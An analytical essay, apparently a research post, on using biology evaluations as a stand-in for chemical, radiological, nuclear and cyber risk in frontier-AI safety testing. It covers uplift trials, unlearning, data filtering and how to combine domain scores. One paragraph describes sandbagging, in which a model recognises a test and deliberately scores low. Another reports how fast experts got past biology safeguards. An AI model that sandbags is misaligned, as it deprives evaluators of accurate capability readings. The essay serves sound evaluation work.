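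For the same reason, a "yes" for radiology and a "no" for biology don't prove that the uplift was larger in radiology. One domain may have landed just above the line and the other just below it. The rule doesn't compare the uplift in the two domains. A stronger test would estimate the difference between the radiological and biological effects, with a margin of error.

There is some doubt about the positive verdict too. Gupta and colleagues mark the radiological domain as meeting the full rule, but in their discussion they report significant radiological uplift only for new plans. Consistent with this, the technical experts gave new radiological plans made with the model a 28% chance of success, against 17% for revised ones. If the uplift was limited to new plans, the model helped, but the radiological domain did not meet the trial's rule.

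In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), expert red-teamers found minimal uplift over what was already on the web in all four CBRN domains, including radiological. For biological, chemical and radiological weapons, the model mostly saved time and left out important detail. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and actionable but contained little that was new. These findings don't contradict the radiological exception found in the other evaluation, because they concern a different model and red-teaming measures uplift less precisely than a controlled trial. But they make it less likely that the radiological domain is always the first to cross a capability threshold.

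### What counts as a severe attack?

The goal of each scenario in Gupta and colleagues' trial was to cause 100 or more casualties or to acquire nuclear material. The 100-casualty minimum is far below the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and closer to the 50 deaths in OpenAI's legal framework. A model could therefore provide material uplift in the trial and still be far from the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

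Which domain crosses its threshold first could also depend on how high the thresholds are. A radiological attack doesn't spread from person to person, so biology may be the only one of the four domains that can reach a threshold set at pandemic-scale harm. If the threshold is 100 casualties, the radiological domain may well come first. The trial is therefore little evidence against using a biology-only test for pandemic-scale harm, but it is evidence against relying on that test to rule out help with smaller attacks.

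### Do materials limit the risk?

Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of its recent risk reports because it considers materials a bigger obstacle than knowledge in those domains. The trial found meaningful uplift only in the radiological domain, but this doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's reasoning. The trial measured how much a model improves a written plan, while Anthropic was judging how much knowledge speeds up the development of an actual weapon.

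Nobody in the trial had to obtain materials. Gupta and colleagues also told the graders to score each step as if the earlier steps had succeeded. A model could therefore score well by improving a late step that few real attackers would reach. The estimates for whole plans avoid this problem because they take every step into account, but they are still opinions about what would happen.

The historical record fits Anthropic's argument better. About 55% of known chemical plots led to the use of a weapon, compared with 26% of biological plots and 7% of radiological ones. The technical experts instead rated the radiological plans most likely to succeed. Perhaps the written plans understated obstacles that have stopped real attackers, or perhaps real attackers failed because they lacked the help that a model can now give. The radiological rate is a rough guide at best because it rests on only 42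 plots, three of which led to use.

Anthropic's argument has two gaps. It includes no measurement of how much a model adds to radiological knowledge, and a model might help people get around the controls on radiological materials, because obtaining them is partly a planning problem. A trial could check this by measuring the uplift for acquisition separately and reporting it to regulators without publishing the details.

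The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons, where the materials are particularly hard to get, and the trial found no nuclear uplift. Anthropic also addresses nuclear risk separately, through a classifier it developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. In preliminary tests, the classifier distinguished concerning nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96% accuracy. Anthropic mentions no similar work on radiological weapons in the footnote explaining its narrower focus. If Anthropic wanted to restore one of the two domains to its assessments, radiological weapons would seem the better choice, based on the trial.

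### Biology and chemistry over time

A trial of one model can't show whether a gap between domains is growing or shrinking. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has better evidence because it has tested more than 30 advanced models since November 2023. It asks each model over 280 biology questions and over 280 chemistry questions, then compares the scores with those of human experts, most of whom have PhDs. The table sets these results beside those from the institute's cybersecurity tests, whose difficulty it rates by the experience a human would need to complete them.

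| Period | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 40% below experts | Below experts | Over 20% success on the easiest tasks by the end of the year |
| Late 2023 | Below experts | Below experts | Under 9% on apprentice-level tasks |
| Early 2024 | First model above experts | Below experts | Just over 10% on apprentice-level tasks |
| Third quarter of 2024 | Above experts | First model above experts | |
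| Late 2024 | Above experts | Above experts | Over 20% on apprentice-level tasks |
| Mid-2025 | Above experts | Above experts | First expert-level task completed |
| Late 2025 | Up to 60% above experts | Catching up with biology | 50% on apprentice-level tasks |

Models passed the experts in biology about half a year before they did so in chemistry. That order suits a developer that uses biology to stand in for chemistry, because a model that hadn't yet passed the experts in biology wouldn't have passed them in chemistry either. But UK AISI found that chemistry was catching up. If that continues, models could reach a later threshold in chemistry first, as happened with the untested domain in the earlier example with two straight lines.

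The half-year gap may also come from the difference in the human experts' scores, since they answered 38% of the biology questions correctly and 48% of the chemistry questions. A model that scored 43% in both subjects would be above the biology experts and below the chemistry experts. To be 60% better than the experts, a model needs about 61% in biology and 77% in chemistry.

On questions about why an experiment has gone wrong, the difference between the two groups of experts was reversed, with biology experts scoring 44% and chemistry experts 38%. Comparing models with experts is a reasonable way to describe progress within a field but a poor way to decide which of two fields is ahead. For that, a developer would need thresholds that mark a similar amount of danger in each field. Being better than a PhD chemist at answering questions isn't such a threshold, because the score also reflects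 plenty of harmless knowledge.

Safeguards against misuse have also improved at different rates across domains. UK AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a reliable way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse improved much less, and the institute often found them much easier to get past, even in the same model. A missed threshold crossing in an untested domain may therefore be harder to contain than a crossing in biology, because the domains that developers watch least can also have the weakest safeguards.

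### Cybersecurity follows its own schedule

Few frameworks use biology to stand in for cybersecurity, and the results show why that would be unwise. Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, so that it has time to respond before a model reaches the more serious one. Its recent models reached the alerts in the cybersecurity and CBRN domains at different times:

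| Model | Cybersecurity alert | CBRN alert |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Reached | Reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro, under an updated framework | Reached | Not reached |

If Google had used CBRN results to decide about cybersecurity, it would have missed the first cybersecurity alert. None of the three models reached the capability threshold itself in either domain, though at first Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached it for CBRN.

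The last row shows how much the order depends on the thresholds. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on one set of biology tests, yet it did not reach the CBRN alert that Deep Think had reached. Google DeepMind explains that its updated framework focuses more directly on expected real-world harm. The results in the two domains diverged partly because Google DeepMind changed what it was measuring, so the table is weak evidence that the underlying abilities diverged.

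Cybersecurity abilities have improved unusually quickly since then. A common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks a model can complete with a given reliability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute reports that it estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. The time horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a developer that planned its testing around the November estimate would have expected less than half the growth implied by the February one.

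Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even the faster trend. They completed nearly all of the AI Security Institute's longest tasks, so the tests could no longer measure their limits. A newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on small, undefended networks. The institute cautions that it has only a few tasks this long and doesn't yet know whether the two models mark a new trend.

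The same model's progress in biology looked less dramatic. It was well ahead of the trend in cybersecurity but still below the bar for novel weapons, with no top ratings in Anthropic's expert tests for them. Because the two results use unrelated scales, they can't show which ability had improved more since the previous model.

OpenAI's Astra models show a similar contrast. In September 2026, Astra met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI later asked two leading experts in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra could devise new biological threats. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes them as saying that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or novel ways.

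This pilot involved two experts and covered only one skill, so it can't establish how far the model was from the Critical threshold for biology. But it suggests that a model can be exceptionally strong in one hazard domain and still lack an important ability in another. A developer that judged Astra's cybersecurity risk by its biology capabilities could have been badly wrong.

### Knowledge and practice within biology

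Tests within a single domain can also give different results. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, improved significantly on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about biological research, but Google DeepMind found no significant change in its ability to troubleshoot virology experiments. A biology result used to judge chemistry risk may therefore depend on which biology test the developer chose.

The difference is larger between answering questions and doing laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues ran a trial of how much AI helps people in biology and summarised earlier ones. Their trial and several of the earlier ones appear below.

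| What participants did | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions or solved tasks on a computer | 57 novices | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Planned how to acquire a weapon, with Claude Opus 4 | 8–10 people per group | Scores 2.53 times as high with AI |
| Wrote attack plans, in the four-domain trial | 45–49 people per group | No material uplift |
| Worked in a laboratory | 153 novices | No significant uplift on the main outcome, modest benefits along the way |
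| Worked in a laboratory, in a pilot study | 10 people | A trend in favour of AI, but too few people to be sure |

The first trial and the larger laboratory trial both used models from around mid-2025, so a difference in model generation is unlikely to explain the gap between their results. Practical skill is a better explanation, because a person still has to carry out a model's instructions correctly at the bench. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for an untrained person.

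Models may still be useful in the laboratory, despite the results there. In studies by UK AISI, novices with access to a model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Unlike a controlled trial, this comparison doesn't prove that the model caused the success, since more determined people may both ask it more questions and work more carefully.

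UK AISI found a clearer effect on written work. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol with a model, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate rises by a smaller factor. If 20% of people succeeded with the internet alone, about 54% would succeed with the model. This large improvement fits the pattern of models helping more with writing than with practical work.

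These differences make it risky to compare two domains using different kinds of test. If a developer measured biology with a laboratory trial and chemistry with a question set, chemistry might look much more dangerous only because questions are easier for models to help with. The comparison between biology and cybersecurity has this problem even when both tests are well designed. A model can carry out a simulated cyberattack from start to finish, so the test comes close to measuring the harmful act. A biology question measures only part of what an attacker would need, and a person would still have to do the physical work.

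## What can break a link that held for earlier models?

A correlation between two risk domains across past models reflects the roughly similar ways developers made those models. If a developer changes something that affects only one domain, the correlation may not hold for the new model, however strong it was.

To see why, split each score into two parts. Let G be a model's general progress, and let b and c stand for whatever affects only its biology or only its chemistry:

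biology = G + b

chemistry = G + c

The two scores rose together in past models because b and c varied little compared with G. If a developer lowers b by 10 points, the biology score also falls by 10. Anyone who uses it to predict the chemistry score will then predict a lower one, although the model's chemistry score hasn't changed.

This delays the alarm. In the earlier example of two straight lines, lowering the stand-in's score by 10 points moves its alarm from month 10 to month 15, so the developer wrongly clears models for seven and a half months instead of two and a half.

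### Removing biology from a model

Developers can reduce a model's hazardous knowledge by filtering, which removes documents before training, or by unlearning, which suppresses knowledge the model already has. Both are sensible safety measures, and a model may be correctly cleared for biology risk after either one, but that result does not justify clearing it for chemistry risk.

The most direct evidence comes from *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026). Das and Roy suppressed hazardous biology knowledge in three small open models and tested them on the biology and chemistry parts of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing gives 25%.

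| Model | Biology before | Biology after | Chemistry before | Chemistry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.8% | 37.8% | 59.9% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 60.9% | 39.0% | 57.2% | 56.8% |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 58.6% | 39.8% | 55.1% | 54.6% |

Before the unlearning, the three models ranked in the same order in biology and chemistry. A straight line through their scores would predict about 39% in chemistry for Qwen3-8B from its new biology score, but the model scored 59%. Three models are too few for a reliable line, and the prediction goes far outside their range. Still, a developer that relied on the old relationship would underestimate chemistry performance in the same way.

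Unlearning can also cause a false alarm when general ability is used as the stand-in. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that one method lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, close to guessing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than a point. An evaluator relying on MMLU would still infer cyber knowledge that the model no longer showed.

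Filtering has similarly narrow effects. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with and without documents on dual-use biology. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. It lowered scores from 43.0% to 35.4% on a multiple-choice biology test, and from 36.3% to 24.4% on a version that didn't show the answer options together. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%. Their comparison of filters has no score for hazardous chemistry, but the small fall in MMLU makes a large fall there unlikely.

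A training-data filter that covers all four CBRN domains should disturb the link between biology and chemistry less than one that covers only some of them. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes such a filter. In the "medium" model, it cut the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's margin over guessing. Performance on ordinary science, code and prose did not drop significantly. The link would survive if the filter worked equally well on biology and chemistry, but the published score pools the domains, so we can't tell whether it did.

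Light filtering may have no visible effect. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, which had no such reduction. The two models scored about the same as each other on both general tests and biology tests. A developer therefore can't assume either that a filter has broken the link or that the link has survived.

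If a model's biology score is lower than its general ability predicts but its chemistry score is not, the link may no longer hold. A developer that tests only biology can still notice the low biology score, which is reason enough to run a chemistry test.

### The gap grows as models improve

Filtering a subject out of the training data can set larger models back more in that subject than smaller ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest model scored about as well as guessing on medical exams, slightly worse than an unfiltered model in biology, and no worse in other subjects. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Smaller models were set back less. Removing whole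 documents instead of individual words and word fragments set the largest model back only about 30-fold in computing power.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same pattern in biology models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well models of different sizes predicted the effects of mutations, using the rank correlation between predictions and laboratory results. The table shows how much that correlation rose between the smallest model (8 million parameters) and the largest (3 billion).

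| Training data | Gain on viral proteins | Gain on other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.196 | 0.232 |
| Without viral proteins | 0.071 | 0.231 |

The filtered models gained only 36% as much on viral proteins but almost exactly as much on the rest. If a filter slowed the stand-in in the two-line example to 36% of its original pace, its score would rise by 0.72 points a month instead of 2. The alarm would come in month 28, more than 20 months after the untested domain had crossed its threshold.

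Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, offer an explanation for the widening gap. They withheld some or all of the training signal for particular skills, such as responding to check in chess. They then compared each model with an unfiltered one that had made the same general progress. Withholding the signal multiplies the odds of a correct answer by:

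(f + τ) / (1 + τ)

Here f is the share of the skill's own examples that the model still learns from, and τ is how much the rest of the data teaches the skill, relative to those examples. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as they improved. The formula then gives these odds, as a share of the unfiltered model's:

| Share of examples kept | Less advanced model | More advanced model |
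|---|---|---|
| Half | 57% | 51% |
| None | 13% | 1.5% |

A filter that removes half the examples has nearly the same effect throughout, so a developer could measure it once and allow for it. When a filter removes every example, the gap keeps growing, so a correction based on an earlier model will be too small. The formula worked without adjustment for responding to check in chess and for recalling capital cities, but it needed an extra fitted parameter for the other skills. The study did not cover hazardous knowledge.

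Better suppression of biology knowledge could make biology an even worse stand-in for chemistry. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge during training in addition to filtering it out. An attacker would then need over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge in a model with a billion parameters. This improves safety in the suppressed field, but the more thoroughly a developer suppresses biology knowledge, the less can be inferred about chemistry from a low biology score.

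### A suppressed score can rise quickly

Filtering a model's training data makes it harder to judge whether a clearance based on biology is sound even for biology. Marosi and Antal trained a 7-billion-parameter model after removing 97% of the usual documents on Rust, a programming language. It predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, against 76% for an unfiltered model. When they restored the documents, the model closed half the gap with 2.1% as much training text as the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

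A model's score before the data was returned poorly predicted how much text it would need. Among models that scored near the bottom, the score ranked pairs correctly only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A measure based on the model's general progress ranked 85% correctly. Models that had progressed further usually needed less data, though Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more retraining to recover than smaller ones.

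A developer that filters biology out of its training data and later adds it back, for instance to make a version for life scientists, should expect the biology score to rise much faster than it has in the past. The model may then reach the biology threshold long after it has become dangerous in chemistry.

### Training that favours one field

After a model has learned from general text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at tasks. They can aim this training at one field, such as code or chemistry. If a biology threshold is standing in for chemistry, extra chemistry training makes its warning come too late, and extra biology training can trigger it before the model's chemistry ability is dangerous.

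Even closely related skills don't always improve together. In chess, a player in check can sometimes block the attack, but never when the attacker is a knight. Marosi and Antal trained a small chess model on 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. The share of its predictions that were legal moves rose from 57% to 90% for knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only option. Both skills are part of "responding to check", much as two hazards can be part of one bundled category. This was a single run of a tiny model, so it shows that narrow training can fail to spread but gives little evidence of how often that happens.

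OpenAI's worst-case tests are a closer example for the bundled category. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in hazardous biology, to estimate what a well-resourced attacker could achieve. The training material included chemistry questions, but they report only biology evaluations for this version. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says the company's safety group concluded that the model did not reach High in the "Biological and Chemical" category. If the extra training had improved the model's chemistry more than its biology, these evaluations would not have shown it.

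A developer can see the warning sign in its training plan before it appears in any score, because it knows which fields it has added tasks for. It can test those fields before and after the new training. If their scores rise unusually fast compared with scores on general tests, the old relationship needs checking.

### Tools help some domains more than others

Web browsing substantially improved gpt-oss-120b's biology results but did little for its cybersecurity results. In the cyber exercises, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the cyber failures to general weaknesses that browsing can't fix, such as poor time management and giving up too early.

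Tools can also undo the effect of a filter. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models passages containing the answers to biology questions, the models answered well. A test without documents would therefore understate what such a model could do with a search tool, though it might not understate how much the model adds to what a person could do by searching alone.

Specialised scientific tools could further weaken the link between biology and chemistry capabilities. Connecting a language model to a protein model may improve its biology without helping its chemistry, and a tool for planning chemical reactions could do the reverse. An alarm based on biology tests will come too late if the new tool helps mainly in chemistry, and may be needless for chemistry if the tool helps mainly in biology. Developers can measure the effect by running the tests for each domain with and without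 the tool. But biological models are usually open-weight, so a user could connect one after the developer has finished testing.

### When people aim at the test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it a target. Stand-ins are especially vulnerable because only one domain's score decides whether the developer needs safeguards. This gives the developer a reason to keep that score down, but little reason to work on the other domain's score.

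A model can score lower without having lost the knowledge. Unlearning researchers commonly remove a set of texts supplied with WMDP, then use its questions to test the removal. *SHRED* (2026) found that the texts and questions match only loosely. In cybersecurity, 46% of the correct answers shared even one long keyword with the texts. The figure for biology was 93%, but many of those matches were coincidences. A model can therefore know things the test doesn't cover, or answer questions using knowledge that wasn't in the removed texts.

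Scores can also be too high, which leads to needless alarms. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, nearly twice the score from random guessing. They also trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, hoping to suppress real knowledge further, but the scores often went up. The researchers suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit patterns in the questions.

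A method for filtering training data can also do well in tests and fail in use. Chen and colleagues tested several ways of detecting harmful documents on artificial examples. When they added the best-performing method to their final filter as a second check, the filter got worse, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than one trained without a filter. They suggest that real training documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

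A developer can detect this kind of error with a second test of the same field, one that nobody used during development. If the two tests show different amounts of improvement, the developer shouldn't use either to judge another domain until it knows why they differ.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model can also score low because it declines to answer. The released version of gpt-oss-120b scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused them, yet it never refused in the cybersecurity tests. That biology score would have been a badly misleading guide to its cyber ability. OpenAI avoided the problem by also testing a version trained not to refuse.

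In principle, a model could recognise a test and do worse on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators would then be late to notice that it had crossed a capability threshold. If it sandbagged equally in every domain, the scores might still rise and fall together, but all of them would be too low. If it sandbagged only in biology, perhaps because the biology tests are the best known, the link between biology and chemistry scores would also break.

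A score that jumps after a little extra training may reveal hidden ability, but Marosi and Antal's models also quickly picked up skills they had never been trained on directly. The speed of the gain is more informative. In chess, models without that direct training needed 5 to 20 times as much data as models that had once had the skill and lost it through unlearning or a change in training.

### When only scale changes

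The link should hold better if a developer only makes a model larger, and the evidence supports this. In the protein study, the unfiltered models all used the same data and the same amount of training. The largest model's predictions were better than the smallest's by similar amounts for viral and other proteins. Marosi and Antal found that withholding 90% of a chess skill's examples delayed the skill by about the same amount of general progress in models from 9.7 million to 3 billion parameters. They could use small models to predict the effect in larger ones.

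The chess result suggests that a filter doesn't necessarily make a stand-in useless. If every model in a series has had the same filter, a developer can measure how biology and chemistry relate under that filter and allow for any widening of the gap. The danger comes from applying a relationship measured before the filter was introduced to models made afterward.

But these were controlled experiments, and commercial models seldom differ only in size. Developers may change the data, the reinforcement learning and the tools all at once between releases. This may partly explain why gains in biology were almost unrelated to gains in chemistry across the successive releases that Jin and colleagues tested.

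Outsiders often can't tell which of these has changed. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models. A regulator who sees a clearance based on biology results would need to know whether, since last measuring chemistry, the developer has changed its biology filter or added training or tools in one field. The developer could answer that without publishing the filter.

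## When does a combined alarm hide one rising risk?

A developer that tests every domain in a bundled category doesn't have to predict chemistry results from biology results, but it still has to combine the results into one verdict, and how it combines them determines which changes it will notice. A composite alarm is a warning computed from the results of several domains. If risk rises in one domain and the alarm stays silent or doesn't change, the alarm has masked the rise.

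Frameworks seldom give a formula for combining domains. OpenAI's High threshold implies that reaching it in either biology or chemistry is enough to trigger it. A general-ability score works more like an average. Company leaders also combine domains when they weigh all the evidence on a category at once, but without a written rule, outsiders can't tell whether several reassuring results could outweigh one alarming result.

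### Three ways to combine four scores

Suppose a developer tests a new model in four domains and has forecast each score from earlier models. Luck on particular questions or a slightly better prompt will make the scores miss the forecasts somewhat, even if nothing dangerous has happened. This noise has a standard deviation of 1 unit in every domain. The new model's chemistry score is 3 units above its forecast, while the other three scores match their forecasts.

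If the developer averages the four scores, the average rises by only a quarter of 3 units, or 0.75. Whether anyone notices depends on how much the average normally varies. Its standard deviation is:

√((1 + 3ρ) / 4)

Here ρ is the correlation between the noise in any two domains. With no correlation, the average's standard deviation is 0.5, so the average has moved by 1.5 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.8, its standard deviation is 0.92, so it has moved by only 0.8 standard deviations. Averaging reduces correlated noise less because a high error in one domain is less likely to coincide with a low error in another that would cancel it.

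The developer could instead sound the alarm if any single domain is too far above its forecast. Chemistry would then count as 3 standard deviations above its forecast, whatever the correlation.

A third option is to compare each domain with the mean of the other three. Chemistry's lead over the others has a standard deviation of:

√(4 × (1 − ρ) / 3)

The difference between the chemistry score and the average of the other three has a standard deviation of 1.15 units with no correlation and 0.52 units with a correlation of 0.8. The 3-unit rise is therefore 2.6 standard deviations in the first case and 5.8 in the second. Correlation helps because noise that raises all four scores equally cancels in the subtraction. When the correlation is above 0.25, the comparison detects the rise more clearly than the chemistry score alone.

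The more strongly the domains are correlated, the worse an averaged score is at detecting a rise in just one of them, and the better it works to compare each domain with the others. Strong correlation is therefore a poor reason to rely on a single averaged score, because that is when looking at each domain separately would be most informative.

The comparison depends on the correlation between departures from the forecasts, which can be much lower than the correlation between scores. For biology and chemistry, Jin and colleagues' data gave a correlation of 0.80 between scores but 0.02 between gains. If departures from forecasts are as weakly correlated as those gains, a developer should expect a rise in one domain alone to show up in the comparison at about 2.6 standard deviations, not 5.8.

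An average can also weight the domains very unequally without anyone intending it. Of the 304 hazard-specific questions in the same study, 265 are about chemistry. If one score pooled them all, a 20-point rise in chemistry would raise it by about 17 points, while a 20-point rise in biology would raise it by fewer than 3.

General indices can also hide a large gain in one skill, which is how Anthropic's Model 2 could be far better than Mythos 5 at diagnosing research problems but score only slightly higher on the company's index.

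### The price of checking every domain

Checking each domain separately gives noise more chances to set off the alarm. Suppose the developer places each alarm line so that noise alone would cross it 5% of the time. With four independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5%

A developer that tests four models a year in four domains runs 16 such tests, and its chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 56%.

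The usual correction divides the permitted 5% chance of a false alarm equally among the four tests, giving each 1.25%. This raises each line from 1.64 to 2.24 standard deviations. The chance that chemistry's 3-unit rise crosses its own line then falls from about 91% to 78%. That is still much higher than the chance of detecting the rise with the average, which is 44% with no correlation and 20% with a correlation of 0.8.

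The table compares the three rules when each has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm overall. Each check in the comparison rule has to be as strict as in the any-domain rule because both rules make four checks.

| What rises | Average | Any domain | Each domain against the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain by 3 units, no correlation | 44% | 78% | 64% |
| One domain by 3 units, correlation of 0.8 | 20% | 78% | Over 99% |
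| All four by 3 units, correlation of 0.8 | 95% | 90% | At most 5% |

The comparison rule fails in the bottom row, where all four domains rise by 3 units. None of them moves relative to the others, so the rule raises an alarm no more often than it would by chance. Models most commonly become more dangerous through general improvement, so a developer also needs a rule that responds to the level of each domain.

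The comparison can also give the same result whether risk rises in one domain or falls in the others. If a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge from a model, chemistry will stand out even though it hasn't changed. That is useful to know because it means biology is no longer a good guide to chemistry, but it isn't a reason to declare the model dangerous.

When the four tests are correlated, the any-domain rule needs a somewhat smaller correction for false alarms. At a correlation of 0.8, the tests tend to give false alarms on the same occasions, so the uncorrected chance of at least one is about 11% instead of 18.5%. With a correction that takes this into account, the rule would catch the chemistry rise about 84% of the time.

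Retesting can produce fewer false alarms than the corrected rule and catch more real rises. Suppose the developer keeps the original 5% lines but retests any domain that crosses its line, and raises the alarm only if that domain crosses again. If the second test's noise is independent of the first's, the overall chance of a false alarm is about 1%, and the developer catches the chemistry rise 83% of the time. But the second test needs different questions, and preferably different people running it, because repeating the same test with the same flawed prompt would probably repeat the mistake.

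How far to go in avoiding false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. If it only leads to another test, a developer can tolerate many of them. If it leads directly to restrictions on users, it can burden them considerably. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. An update in August cut biology-related interventions by about 85%. Anthropic considered the broad block worthwhile because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, but few developers would want to impose one because of a single noisy score.

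### When one domain falls as another rises

Noise is only part of the problem with averages. A fall in one domain can hide a rise in another even if every score is exact. Suppose the threshold is 70 in each of these domains:

| | Biological | Chemical | Radiological | Nuclear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 60 | 55 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| New model | 40 | 75 | 50 | 35 | 50 |

The new model has crossed the chemical threshold, but the average hasn't changed because the 20-point fall in biology offsets the 20-point rise in chemistry. A developer could produce this pattern by filtering biology out of the training data while adding chemistry tasks. The better the filter works, the more the chemistry score can rise without raising the average.

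An average of risk scores is a composite indicator, a single number built from several measures. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), prepared with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives technical guidelines for such indicators. In an average, a good result on one measure can make up for a bad result on another, which specialists call "compensability". This is sometimes desirable, since a student with weak marks in history and strong ones in maths may deserve to pass the year. It is a problem for risk scores, because a model that has become worse at biology is no less dangerous in chemistry.

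A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together and takes a root, is a common way to limit compensability, but it makes the problem worse when applied to danger scores. It penalises low scores, which is useful when low scores are bad. The United Nations uses one in its Human Development Index so that a high income can't fully make up for poor health. In a hazard domain, however, high scores are the bad ones. In the example, the geometric mean falls from 49.0 to 47.9 when the model crosses a threshold, making the model look slightly safer.

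A developer could give high scores extra weight by squaring all the scores, averaging them, and taking the square root. The result then rises from 50.9 to 52.3, which is the right direction but easy to overlook. The highest single score rises from 60 to 75, which clearly shows that a threshold has been crossed. When any one domain in a category is enough to cause severe harm, the natural summary is the highest score measured against its own threshold.

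Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine several outcomes into a "composite endpoint". The POISE trial, published in 2008, gave the heart drug metoprolol or a placebo to 8,351 patients having non-cardiac surgery. Its main endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths, non-fatal heart attacks and non-fatal cardiac arrests.

| Outcome | Metoprolol | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Composite endpoint | 5.8% | 6.9% |
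| Heart attack | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| Death from any cause | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| Stroke | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The drug improved the composite endpoint. For every 1,000 patients treated, there were about 15 fewer heart attacks, but also about 8 more deaths and 5 more strokes. The composite hid part of this harm because heart attacks were more common than cardiovascular deaths and dominated the total. It hid another part because it left out non-fatal strokes and deaths from other causes. Doctors could see the harm only because the researchers also published each outcome separately.

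The trial suggests that readers of a combined verdict about a model need to see the result for each domain, to check whether the results moved in the same direction, and to know which domains were left out. Labeling a table "chemical and biological" is misleading if it contains only biology results, however carefully the developer combined the rows.

### After the alarm has sounded

The any-domain rule avoids offsetting, but it can still hide a rise in one domain once the category has reached its threshold. Suppose biology is at 75, above a threshold of 70, and chemistry then rises from 40 to 74. The model can now help with two kinds of weapon instead of one, but the highest score is still 75, so the category's published verdict is still High.

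OpenAI rates biological and chemical risk as a single category, and ChatGPT agent was the first model it rated High there. If a later model with the same rating also crossed the High threshold in chemistry, its label would not change. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, staff also have little reason to check for this, because biological evaluations decide the rating and the rating determines the required safeguards.

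A label can also hide growth within a single domain, because two models can share it even when their developer considers one considerably more dangerous. Anthropic calls its thresholds for known and novel weapons "CB-1" and "CB-2", and it placed both Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 in CB-1. But it said that keeping Mythos 5 below CB-2 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

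Anthropic did respond to this difference by putting much broader restrictions on biology in Fable 5. A developer that pays attention can act without a change of label. But the extra attention went to biology, and the joint label doesn't show whether chemistry had advanced as far or whether anyone had checked.

An unnoticed second crossing may do no harm. If the safeguards already protect against chemical misuse and are strong enough for what the model can now do, the developer would have had little to change. The main argument for bundling domains is that the safeguards for one domain can be in place before another needs them. That argument depends on the safeguards covering the whole category.

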